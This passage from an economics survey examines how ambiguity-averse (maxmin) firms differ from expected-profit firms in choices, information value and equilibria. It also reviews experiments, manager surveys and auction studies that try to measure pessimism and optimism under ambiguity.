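A more abstract version of their lemma applies to a firm that cannot use lotteries but chooses from a continuous range of prices or outputs. It requires expected profit to be quasiconcave in the firm's choice under every prior, which means profit has a single peak or plateau. It also requires upper semicontinuity, a weaker form of continuity.

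### A choice that no single prior supports

These conditions fail when a firm has only a few separate options and cannot choose among them by lottery. Suppose technical standards A and B are competing, and a firm must build its product before it knows which will win. It can build for A, build for B, or build a flexible product that works with either but earns less.

| Firm's choice | Profit if A wins | Profit if B wins | Expected profit if A wins with probability p | Maxmin value if p could be anything |
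|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for A | 1 | 0 | p | 0 |
| Build for B | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Flexible product | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the coin toss, a maxmin firm that has no idea which standard will win builds the flexible product. No single prior supports this choice, because either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5. A less ignorant firm makes the same choice whenever its range for p extends below 0.4 and above 0.6.

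If the firm can commit to a coin toss between A and B, it expects 0.5 whichever standard wins, so it prefers the toss to the flexible product. A firm with a single prior of p = 0.5 is indifferent between the toss and either standard and also prefers the toss to the flexible product, so the difference between the two models disappears.

Greinecker and Kuzmics describe a similar test using Ellsberg's two urns, but with 49 white and 51 black balls in the known urn. Anyone who bets on white from that urn when they could bet on either colour from the unknown urn must be averse to ambiguity, because under any single prior, at least one colour from the unknown urn wins with a probability of at least one half. Tossing a coin to choose the colour, a hedge Howard Raiffa pointed out for Ellsberg's bets in 1961, removes the difference in predictions here too.

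Risk aversion could also explain why a firm chooses the flexible product. If utility is the square root of profit, the flexible product is worth 0.63, and a firm with p = 0.5 prefers it to either standard. That firm would still choose it if it could commit to a toss, which is worth 0.5, whereas a risk-neutral maxmin firm would switch to the toss. Experimenters can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying people in chances of winning a single prize. *A note on comparative ambiguity aversion and justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015), the working-paper version of the 2016 article, discusses this method.

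### Would a firm accept the result of a coin toss?

Once the coin lands on A, a maxmin firm again values building for A at 0 and the flexible product at 0.4, so it wants to ignore the result. In the working paper, Battigalli and colleagues argue that a promise to follow a random device is credible only if every option the device might pick is itself optimal. Otherwise, the decision maker must irrevocably hand over the choice.

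People who carry out every plan that was optimal beforehand cannot be distinguished from people with a single prior. Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, therefore proposes a model of people who carry out optimal plans that involve no randomisation, but whose preferences do not change when they learn how a coin has landed. In this model, attitudes to ambiguity do affect behaviour.

A person may also doubt that tossing a coin removes the uncertainty. Saito treats this doubt as a subjective belief and shows how to identify it from the person's preferences over sets of options.

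Few firms choose investments by tossing a coin, but many can split them, as in the launch example. Building half a plant for each standard may also earn 0.5 whichever standard wins. If the second line adds a set-up cost of 0.15, the split earns only 0.35 and the maxmin firm chooses the flexible product again. We should therefore expect the two models to differ most over large, indivisible projects.

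### Comparing one firm's choices

The equivalence results give a prior for each decision separately, and these priors may conflict, as they do for the maxmin firm that refused both the product and the accessory in the first launch example.

The same test works for the two standards even if the firm can commit to a coin toss. Suppose the firm chooses between A and the flexible product on one occasion, and between B and the flexible product on another. A maxmin firm with no idea which standard will win picks the flexible product both times. An expected-profit firm would pick it over A only if p were at most 0.4, and over B only if p were at least 0.6.

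Planning ahead can remove this difference too. If the firm knows that a fair draw will decide which of the two offers it receives, it can plan to accept whichever standard is on offer. That plan earns an average of 0.5 whichever standard wins, compared with 0.4 from always building the flexible product. A maxmin firm that can commit to a plan therefore adopts it, as would an expected-profit firm with p = 0.5.

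Greinecker and Kuzmics apply this reasoning to financial markets. Suppose an asset will end up worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader who can buy or sell up to one unit thinks the probability of 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A maxmin trader who learns the price before deciding buys below −0.6, sells above 0.6 and does not trade in between. A trader with a single prior would be willing not to trade at only one price. Economists have used this range of prices without trade to explain why many people do not own shares.

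The no-trade gap closes if traders place limit orders, which fix in advance how much to buy or sell at each price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and is unrelated to the asset's final value. Whether the asset ends up at 1 or −1, an order to buy below 0 and sell above 0 earns 0.18 more on average than one that leaves the gap. The maxmin trader therefore chooses an order that would also be optimal under some single prior. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version that allows for informative prices and risk aversion. They also show that, when the model has a set of priors, the single prior can come from the closed convex hull of that set, so it need not be more extreme than the trader's own priors.

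A firm that does not plan across situations in this way may respond less to changes in its costs. In the example with two demand curves, the maxmin firm keeps its output at 0.3 for any unit cost from 0.10 to 0.25. The next table compares this firm with one that gives the steep curve a fixed probability of 1/3, with the rival's output fixed at 0.3 in both cases.

| Unit cost | Maxmin output | Output under the fixed prior | Probability of the steep curve that would justify 0.3 |
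|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.263 | 0 |

Each maxmin choice also maximizes expected profit under some prior, but that prior would have to change whenever the firm's cost did, even though a change in cost gives the firm no information about demand. The sticky prices in the model by Ilut and colleagues depend on a similar kink in demand as the firm perceives it. An expected-profit firm would also keep its output steady if actual demand had a kink, for example because rivals matched price cuts but not price rises, so telling the two models apart requires independent evidence on demand.

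Both the maxmin and the expected-profit model assume that a firm's choice does not change when an option it had rejected disappears. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, disputes this assumption for people who want a choice that holds up under many reasonable priors. Whether a choice holds up depends on the alternatives, and Nehring argues that such people may reasonably violate the usual consistency conditions. Evidence that firms change their choices when a rejected option disappears would count against both models.

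### What a firm will pay for information

Suppose a consultant can tell the firm which standard will win. With this advice the firm earns 1 before paying the fee. A risk-neutral firm with a single prior expects at least 0.5 without the advice, so it would pay at most 0.5. A maxmin firm with no idea which standard will win would earn 0.4 from the flexible product without the advice, so it would pay up to 0.6. If it could commit to a coin toss, it would pay no more than 0.5.

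A maxmin decision maker may also pay to avoid information, as the bettor with the three-colour urn would. An expected-profit firm never does this when it faces no rivals. (With rivals, it may gain from being known not to have the information.)

The prediction that ambiguity-averse people may refuse free information depends on how they revise their priors. It fails if plans must stay optimal at every stage, as Hanany and colleagues require. In one of their examples, by contrast, a player who updates by Bayes' rule and expects to depart from the original plan sometimes takes an outside option, even though another available plan would give a higher payoff in every state. Refusing free information would therefore be evidence against the expected-profit model, but accepting it would not be evidence against ambiguity aversion.

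### Firms that must share a prior

Some prior may explain each firm's output even when no single prior explains both. For example, when two identical maxmin firms face the two demand curves, one may produce 0.4 and the other 0.2. Producing 0.4 is optimal only for a firm that is certain of the flat curve, and producing 0.2 only for one that is certain of the steep curve. If the firms maximized expected profit under a shared prior, they would produce equal amounts.

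Using the smooth ambiguity model again, Hanany and colleagues give an example of play that can arise among players with the same beliefs only when players are averse to ambiguity. We can recast their game as a manufacturer deciding whether to launch a device. The device has design I or design II, and only the manufacturer knows which. After a launch, each of its two suppliers chooses between a standard part and a special part that suits only one of the designs. The manufacturer earns 2 from a launch if both suppliers choose the standard part and 0 otherwise. It earns 1 if it does not launch.

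| Supplier's choice | Supplier's profit under design I | Supplier's profit under design II |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1, standard part | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier 1, special part | 0 | 2.5 |
| Supplier 2, standard part | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier 2, special part | 2.5 | 0 |

Let q be the probability of design I after a launch. If the suppliers maximise expected profit, supplier 1 makes the standard part only if q is at least 0.6, and supplier 2 only if q is at most 0.4. With a common prior, at least one of them makes the special part, so the manufacturer never launches.

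Now suppose both suppliers give equal weight to two possibilities, that the design is certainly I and that it is certainly II, and have an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 1. According to the proof in the online appendix by Hanany and colleagues, each supplier then makes the standard part with probability 0.84. Both do so with probability 0.70, so the manufacturer earns 1.40 on average from a launch and launches whichever design it has.

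The standard part protects supplier 1 against design I and supplier 2 against design II. Each supplier gives extra weight to the design under which it does worse, so supplier 1 acts as if q were 0.6 and supplier 2 as if it were 0.4. Maxmin suppliers would behave similarly. If both thought q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, both would always make the standard part, and a launch would earn 2.

Expected-profit suppliers with different priors, such as 0.7 and 0.3, would also make the standard part. Hanany and colleagues prove general results about what ambiguity aversion changes, which depends on what the observer assumes about beliefs. In the smooth model, these beliefs are the weights players give to different priors.

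| Observer's assumption about beliefs | Effect of ambiguity aversion on the set of possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Known and fixed | May add, remove or replace equilibria |
| Unknown, but the same for all players | Can only add equilibria |
| Unknown, and may differ between players | No effect if players can randomise |
| Unknown, may differ, and players cannot randomise | Can only add equilibria |

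A player may even create ambiguity on purpose. In another of their examples, a large country wants two small ones to make peace. Peace would give one small country 5 and the other 4, a total of 9. If talks fail, the large country can punish one of them, leaving it with 0 and the other with 10. If the small countries maximise expected payoffs and share a prior, at least one of them expects to gain from ending the talks, because the total is then at least 10. But if the large country keeps it ambiguous which one it would punish, and the small countries are sufficiently averse to ambiguity (a coefficient of about 0.22 is enough), both prefer peace.

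Such differences can disappear when there are only two players, each unsure about the other's choices. *Ambiguous Act Equilibria* (Bade, 2007) keeps the Nash requirement that players know each other's strategies, but allows a strategy to be ambiguous because it may depend on something with unknown odds. In Bade's example, a professor chooses an exam topic by the number of leaves a basil plant has grown. If two players are averse to uncertainty and have transitive and monotonic preferences, an observer of their actions cannot tell whether they are averse to ambiguity or maximise expected utility.

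Bade (2011) reports in *Ambiguous act equilibria* that this equivalence fails with more than two players. Two players may then act on different beliefs about a third, as the suppliers did about the design, and no single mixed strategy matches both. For a duopoly, Bade's result implies that the price of 3.81 in the first example depends on firms not fully trusting a correct forecast, since ambiguity aversion alone would not produce it.

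### Can a model with free beliefs fit anything?

An advocate of expected profit could dismiss most of these differences by letting priors vary between firms and over time. Advocates of maxmin reply that such a model can fit almost anything. In the price example, if a rival could charge anything from 1 to 5, any price from 3.25 to 4.25 can be justified by some prior, and the model rules out only prices outside that range.

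The maxmin model has the same weakness in a stronger form. A set of priors can contain just one, so a maxmin model with a free set can fit everything that an expected-profit model can. Battigalli and colleagues find something similar in the smooth model, where greater ambiguity aversion never rules out a choice that some belief could justify and may make other choices justifiable. We therefore learn less from observing a person's choice when that person is more ambiguity-averse.

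Either model becomes testable if the beliefs it assigns to firms must stay the same across observations. Suppose we know the demand curve and see both firms charge 3.81 when the unit cost is 1. The next table shows what each assumption predicts if both firms' costs rise to 2.

| Assumption | Price at a cost of 1 | Price at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Maxmin with γ = 0.2 | 3.81 | 4.50 |
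| A fixed forecast that the rival charges 3.25 | 3.81 | 4.31 |
| Any forecast from unit cost to 5 | 3.25–4.25 | 4.00–4.75 |

The first price rules out correct forecasts. A second price of 4.50 would favour maxmin over the fixed forecast, but it would fit equally well with an expected-profit firm that always assigned a 0.2 probability to its rival pricing at cost. We could never distinguish that firm from the maxmin firm using only data on prices and costs. We would also need to know what the firms forecast or how often price wars occur.

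Assuming that firms with the same information share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule is a weaker restriction on an expected-profit model than assuming that their priors are correct. In a maxmin model, the modeller has to fix the set of priors in advance, including the worst action the rival could take.

With a restricted set of priors, a maxmin model can rule out choices that an expected-profit model allows. The following example adapts one from Battigalli and colleagues to the two standards. Suppose the firm can also build a partly compatible product that earns 0.3 if A wins and 0.8 if B wins. An expected-profit firm with p = 0.5 would choose it, because its expected profit is 0.55. A maxmin firm would never choose it if each of its priors must assign probability 1 to one standard or the other. The firm builds for A if all its priors assign probability 1 to A, and for B if they all assign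 probability 1 to B. If its priors differ, it builds the flexible product, which earns at least 0.4, while the partly compatible one could earn only 0.3.

The next table lists observations that would count against any expected-profit model with a single prior, and what we would have to establish in each case.

| Observation | What we would have to establish |
|---|---|
| A firm builds the flexible product | It is neutral towards risk and cannot split the investment or commit to a coin toss |
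| It refuses A in one choice and B in another | Its information did not change, and it did not plan the two choices together |
| Its output does not respond to its own costs | Actual demand has no kink, and changing output is free |
| It pays more than 0.5 to learn which standard will win | It is neutral towards risk and has no way to hedge |
| It pays to avoid information | Rivals do not react to what it knows |
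| Firms act on conflicting forecasts | They have the same information and started with the same prior |
| A firm does not respond optimally to its own forecast | It reported its whole forecast honestly, including the chance of a price war |

Experimenters can arrange many of these conditions, but they are much harder to check in a real market.

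## What do experiments and data on firms show?

People who compete in experiments are not consistently pessimistic under ambiguity, and in some games they are optimistic. Surveys show that many managers are unable to settle on one probability, which is consistent with maxmin models, but they do not show that managers plan for the worst case.

### Entry into markets of unknown size

*Ambiguous Information and Market Entry* (Brandts and Yao, 2010) reports experiments with 184 students in Barcelona. In the main experiment, 84 students played 50 rounds in groups of seven. In each round, a player could stay out and earn 12 points or enter one of two markets. A market with capacity c and m entrants paid each entrant 12 + 2(c − m) points. Capacity was equally likely to be 1.1 or 3.1 in both markets, but players knew these odds for only one market.

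If players maximised expected points, two would enter the market with known odds. Maxmin players who knew nothing about the odds in the other, ambiguous market would plan for a capacity of 1.1, at which a lone entrant earns 12.2 points and two entrants earn 10.2 each, so only one would enter. The students instead entered the ambiguous market more often than the one with known odds.

| Rounds | Average entrants, known odds | Average entrants, unknown odds | Groups with more entry under unknown odds |
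|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1.77 | 2.20 | 10 of 12, with 2 ties |
| 26–50 | 1.89 | 2.05 | 9 of 12 |

The difference in the later rounds is less certain. Brandts and Yao count ten groups there, but their group averages show nine, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 7 per cent of the time.

To find the cause, Brandts and Yao ran two simpler experiments. In one, 25 students with no rivals chose between a sure payment, a lottery with known odds and an ambiguous lottery. They picked the two lotteries equally often, about 29 per cent of the time each. In the other, 75 students played in groups of five with a single market, and about as many entered when they knew the odds as when they did not. The preference for ambiguity therefore appeared only when players had both rivals and a choice of markets. Brandts and Yao suggest that complexity makes people overconfident, but they did not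 test this.

Learning may also explain some of these choices. Players who had just earned the top payoff of 16.2 points returned to the same market 71 per cent of the time if it was the ambiguous one, but only 43 per cent if they knew its odds. A player with a single prior might do the same, because a high payoff suggests that high capacity is likely in the ambiguous market but doesn't change odds the player already knows.

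The experiment tests how players respond to ambiguity about the size of the market. They were unsure about their rivals in both markets, so comparing the two does not show how they respond to ambiguity about rivals' choices.

### Attitudes to another player's choice

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, studied that kind of ambiguity with 228 people in Berlin, nearly all of them students. Each played two games, a stag hunt and an entry game, against another participant. In both, one option paid 20 or 15 euros and the other paid 25 or 5. Players got the higher amount for their option if both chose the same option in the stag hunt, or different options in the entry game.

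Bruttel and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of the others would choose each option. Participants also stated the lowest sum they would accept instead of playing each option, and priced lotteries with the same payoffs and known odds. The researchers could then compare each game with a lottery whose odds matched the player's own estimate. Risk aversion and the estimate are the same in both, so neither can explain a difference in value.

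Suppose a risk-neutral player chooses the 25-or-5 option and thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either option. The matching lottery is worth 15 euros. An optimist who acts as if the chance of winning 25 were 0.7 values the option at 19. The same optimism lowers the value of the rejected option from 17.50 to 16.50, because that option pays well only if the other player does the opposite. A player who dislikes depending on someone else would value both options less. Pricing both options therefore separates optimism from a general dislike of depending on someone else.

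| Source of uncertainty | Median shift in the chance of the higher payoff | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with unknown odds | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Stag hunt | −0.07 | 41 | 73 |
| Entry game | +0.21 | 92 | 26 |

Bruttel and colleagues found no general liking or dislike for depending on another player. The table covers 125 participants because the researchers excluded people who gave inconsistent answers, such as valuing the option they chose less than the one they rejected. Excluding them raises measured optimism. With 223 participants, the median shifts are −0.13 in the stag hunt and +0.10 in the entry game, and both still differ clearly from zero.

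If a maxmin player with a contaminated prior thinks the higher payoff has an even chance, the player would lower that chance by γ/2. The median shift in the stag hunt would then correspond to a γ of 0.13. Maxmin cannot produce the positive shift found in the entry game, which requires some optimism (λ above 0).

The entry game involves strategic substitutes, like quantity competition, and the stag hunt involves strategic complements, like price competition. If firms behaved like these players, optimism would raise output in quantity competition and pessimism would lower prices in price competition, so buyers would gain in both. But the comparison with quantity competition is loose, because a player who took the 20-or-15 option in the entry game hoped the other would take the 25-or-5 one, whereas a firm competing on quantity always hopes its rival will produce less.

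Results also vary by game in other experiments. According to Bruttel and colleagues, Asen Ivanov found in 2011 that 32 per cent of players liked uncertainty about others' choices and 22 per cent disliked it. Ben Greiner found in 2016 that people would pay a lot to avoid depending on a partner's decision, even when they thought the partner would probably treat them well. David Kelsey and Sara le Roux found in 2015 that aversion to uncertainty about another player may exceed aversion to ambiguity outside games. Brandts and Yao also cite an experiment by Martin Kocher and Stefan Trautmann in which most people preferred an auction for a prospect with known odds to one for an ambiguous prospect.

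### Are entrepreneurs less averse to ambiguity?

Two large experiments give little support to Knight's view that entrepreneurs are less averse to ambiguity than other people. In a 2013 study, Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 chief executives in China's Yangzi delta with 200 other people. The executives were no more willing to accept risk or ambiguity, but they were more willing to compete and to trust others. In a 2016 study, Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees, 2,288 people in all. The entrepreneurs stood out for being less averse to losses, but not for their attitudes to risk or ambiguity.

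These results suggest that bets with unknown odds are a poor guide to how an entrepreneur will respond to a rival. The Chinese executives' willingness to compete fits the model of optimistic entrants, but it also fits overconfidence. In a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, too many players entered a market when payoffs depended on their relative skill. Entry decisions alone do not distinguish an overconfident entrant, whose best estimate of its chances is mistaken, from an optimistic one, which may have a correct estimate but put extra weight on the best case.

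### Managers who answer with a range

Most business surveys that measure uncertainty ask managers for a single probability. In *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) asked German manufacturers every quarter from 2013 to 2017 how likely their sales were to increase. Managers could answer with one probability, a range or "don't know".

Managers gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent in 18 per cent of the answers analysed, and 28 per cent of the remaining answers were ranges. Among 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76 per cent gave a range at least once. The average range ran from 30 to 47 per cent. A 2022 presentation of *Uncertainty is More Than Risk* breaks the answers down by type of firm.

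| Type of firm | Share of answers that were ranges | Firms that gave a range at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32% | 82% |
| Large | 25% | 75% |
| Non-exporting | 33% | 82% |
| Exporting | 26% | 76% |
| Slow-growing | 30% | 85% |
| Fast-growing | 27% | 71% |

A firm that gave a range did so again in the next quarter only 45 per cent of the time. Ranges became more common during the Greek debt crisis in 2015. They were also more common when a firm forecast little change in its sales, which is when it is hardest to predict whether sales will rise.

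The managers who gave ranges do not seem to have been less capable. In a 2018 follow-up, about 80 per cent of firms used regular quantitative planning, whether or not they had ever given a range. The midpoints of the ranges were about as accurate as the single probabilities, though neither was very accurate. Nearly two-thirds of firms said they would use a range when they expected unusual sales, and about 40 per cent when they were being particularly cautious. A range may therefore reflect both perceived ambiguity and the manager's attitude to it.

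The survey gives a rough idea of how large γ might be. With a contaminated prior, the range for the probability of an event is exactly γ wide. If managers applied the maxmin rule to the ranges they reported, γ would average 0.17 in those answers. If each single probability counts as a range of zero width, the average across all uncertain answers would be about 0.05. In the Cournot example, two firms needed a γ of 0.5 to produce as little as a cartel. But managers were forecasting their own sales one quarter ahead, and they may know much less about a new rival. The survey also does not show which probability in the range they act on.

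More recent studies of German manufacturers measure uncertainty in general and do not isolate ambiguity. *Uncertainty and Change* (Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues, 2021; revised October 2025) finds that managers are more uncertain after unusually high or unusually low growth. This is consistent with the idea that γ is smaller in settled markets. Lautenbacher found that firms whose uncertainty changed at the start of the COVID-19 recession did not wait and see, although models of the option to wait predict that they would. Firms did postpone investment and cut staff when their expectations changed.

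### Separating pessimism from risk aversion in auctions

Auction records show how competing bidders behaved. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. Bidders know what the item is worth to them but not to their rivals. Pessimistic bidders fear that rivals value it highly, so they bid more, much as a pessimistic firm in a price war charges less. Ma and Riedel show in *First-price Sealed-bid Auctions with Smoothly Ambiguity-Averse Bidders* that bids also rise with ambiguity aversion in the smooth model.

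Risk aversion raises bids too, because a risk-averse bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. Suppose values are evenly spread from 0 to 1, so the true probability that a rival's value is below v is v. A pessimist acts as if this probability were lower, such as v² or v(1+v)/2. The next table compares two such pessimists with bidders whose beliefs are correct. The risk-averse bidder's utility is the square root of profit, and the others are risk-neutral.

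| Bidder | Bid as a share of value, lowest values | Bid as a share of value, highest value | Rise in lowest bids with a third bidder | Rise in highest bid with a third bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| Correct beliefs, risk-averse | 0.67 | 0.67 | 20% | 20% |
| Pessimist, v² | 0.67 | 0.67 | 20% | 20% |
| Pessimist, v(1+v)/2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 33% | 27% |

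The risk-averse bidder and the v² pessimist make the same bids as each other however many rivals they face, so no bidding data can distinguish them. The v(1+v)/2 pessimist is easier to detect, because adding a third bidder raises the lowest bids by more than the highest.

Aryal and Kim (2015), in *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models*, use this kind of difference to estimate risk aversion and pessimism separately. Their method relies on three assumptions:

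- The number of bidders is unrelated to how much they value the item.
- Risk aversion has a particular form, called constant relative risk aversion, as in the example.
- Bidders never treat any value in the range as having zero density, which rules out the v² pessimist.

If researchers assume a particular form of risk aversion, they can infer how risk-averse bidders are from the lowest bids, and how pessimistic they are from the way other bids change with the number of bidders. Aryal and Kim prove that without this assumption, maxmin and expected utility can explain the same bids, even if the number of bidders varies at random.

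They also show that γ has no effect on bids. With a contaminated prior, the worst case is that a rival has the highest possible value. This multiplies the perceived chance of beating each rival by 1−γ, whatever the bid, so the best bid stays the same. Similarly, γ did not affect output in the Cournot model with zero costs. Auction data of this kind can reveal other forms of pessimism, but cannot provide an estimate of γ.

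### What the auction data show

In an earlier version of the paper, Aryal and Kim (2013) estimated risk aversion from the highest bids instead. They assumed that a bidder with the highest possible value knows that no rival has a higher one, and so faces no ambiguity. With this method, they found risk aversion and ambiguity aversion in both US Forest Service timber auctions and a 1989 laboratory experiment. In *Empirical relevance of ambiguity in first-price auctions*, Aryal, Grundl and colleagues (2018) again found evidence of ambiguity in Pacific Northwest timber auctions, using a method that allows for differences between auctions that researchers cannot see.

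Timber is a plausible setting for ambiguity because bidders find it hard to judge what a tract is worth. The laboratory result is harder to interpret. The experimenters drew values evenly from a range, and experimenters usually tell bidders so. If these bidders knew, their high bids would suggest that they misjudged the odds rather than that they faced ambiguity.

More generally, we cannot tell from bids whether bidders are averse to ambiguity or have mistaken beliefs. A bidder whose only prior was v(1+v)/2 would bid exactly like the maxmin bidder in the table. The method compares the true distribution of values with the one bidders act on, and attributes the gap to ambiguity.

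Bidders may also be unsure how many rivals they face. *Not Knowing the Competition* finds that first-price auctions raised different revenue from English auctions, in which bidders openly outbid one another. It finds that the main reason is this uncertainty combined with risk aversion, an explanation that does not require ambiguity aversion.

*Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity* (Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren, 2007) reports an experiment on how ambiguity affects bids. At the University of Michigan, 160 participants bid in pairs over 30 rounds. The computer drew each bidder's value from either a low or a high distribution. Half the participants knew that the chance of the low distribution was 70 per cent, and the other half did not.

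In the first-price auctions, participants bid less when they did not know the chance, whereas maxmin predicts that they would bid more if they consider a wide range of chances. The difference was statistically significant over the first five rounds but not over all 30. Ambiguity had no significant effect in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and ambiguity should not matter.

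Chen and colleagues conclude that the bidders liked ambiguity. Their estimates assume that a bidder who is neutral toward ambiguity would give each distribution a probability of one half. If participants believed that low values were more likely than this assumption implies, they would bid less even without liking ambiguity. The bids also fit the theory poorly. Ambiguity should affect only bidders with values in the upper half of the range, but over the first five rounds the difference in bids was significant only in the lower half.

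Chen and colleagues mention another explanation, that a pessimist may expect to draw low values, assume that the rival is in the same position, and therefore bid less. Bids that seem to show optimism about a rival could then come from pessimism about one's own values.

### Testing the predictions for output and prices

None of these studies estimates γ for firms competing in quantities or prices, or directly tests the prediction that pessimism raises prices under quantity competition and lowers them under price competition. The timber data come from real competitors, but γ does not affect their bids. The entry experiments offer players only a few options instead of a range of outputs or prices.

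A direct test could have the same people compete in both quantities and prices, and ask each for a forecast of the rival's choice. In the earlier Cournot example with a unit cost of 0.2 and γ = 0.2, a pessimistic firm that expects its rival to produce 0.25 produces only 0.25 itself, although 0.275 would maximise its expected profit. A pessimistic Bertrand firm would likewise charge less than the best response to its own forecast. The experimenter would look for both gaps, and could use lotteries with known odds, as Bruttel and colleagues did, to measure how much of each comes from risk aversion.
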